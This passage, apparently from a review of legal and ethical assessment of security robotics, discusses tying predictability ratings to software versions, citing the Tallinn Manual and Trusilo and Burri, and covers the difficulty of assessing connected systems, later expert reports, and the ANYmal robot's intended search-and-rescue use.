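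The chapter also gives a reason to tie ratings to software versions. It cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, for the rule that any significant change to a weapon requires a new legal review. Trusilo and Burri conclude that a state may no longer comply with the law of armed conflict once an autonomous cyber weapon goes beyond its predicted behaviour or changes that behaviour by learning. By the same reasoning, a green rating for predictability should lapse when the software changes significantly.

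They also question whether evaluators can assess connected systems one at a time. If one program commands a swarm of drones and their supply vehicles, it is hard to say where the system begins and ends, and assessing the whole may give a different result from assessing each part.

Later publications offer broader advice. *Legal and Ethical Dimensions of Robotics in the Security Sector* (Burri and Christen, 2022) is an expert report on robots for disaster relief and armed conflict, with seven recommendations. *Eight Recommendations for Ethical and Legal Assessments of Robotic Systems* (Burri, Christen and colleagues, 2024) covers robots that interact with people.

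The 2020 ratings would be easier to judge if the robots had since built up a record in their intended use. But in December 2022, the Swiss government's *Security robotics for Switzerland* still described search and rescue as a possible future use for ANYmal.
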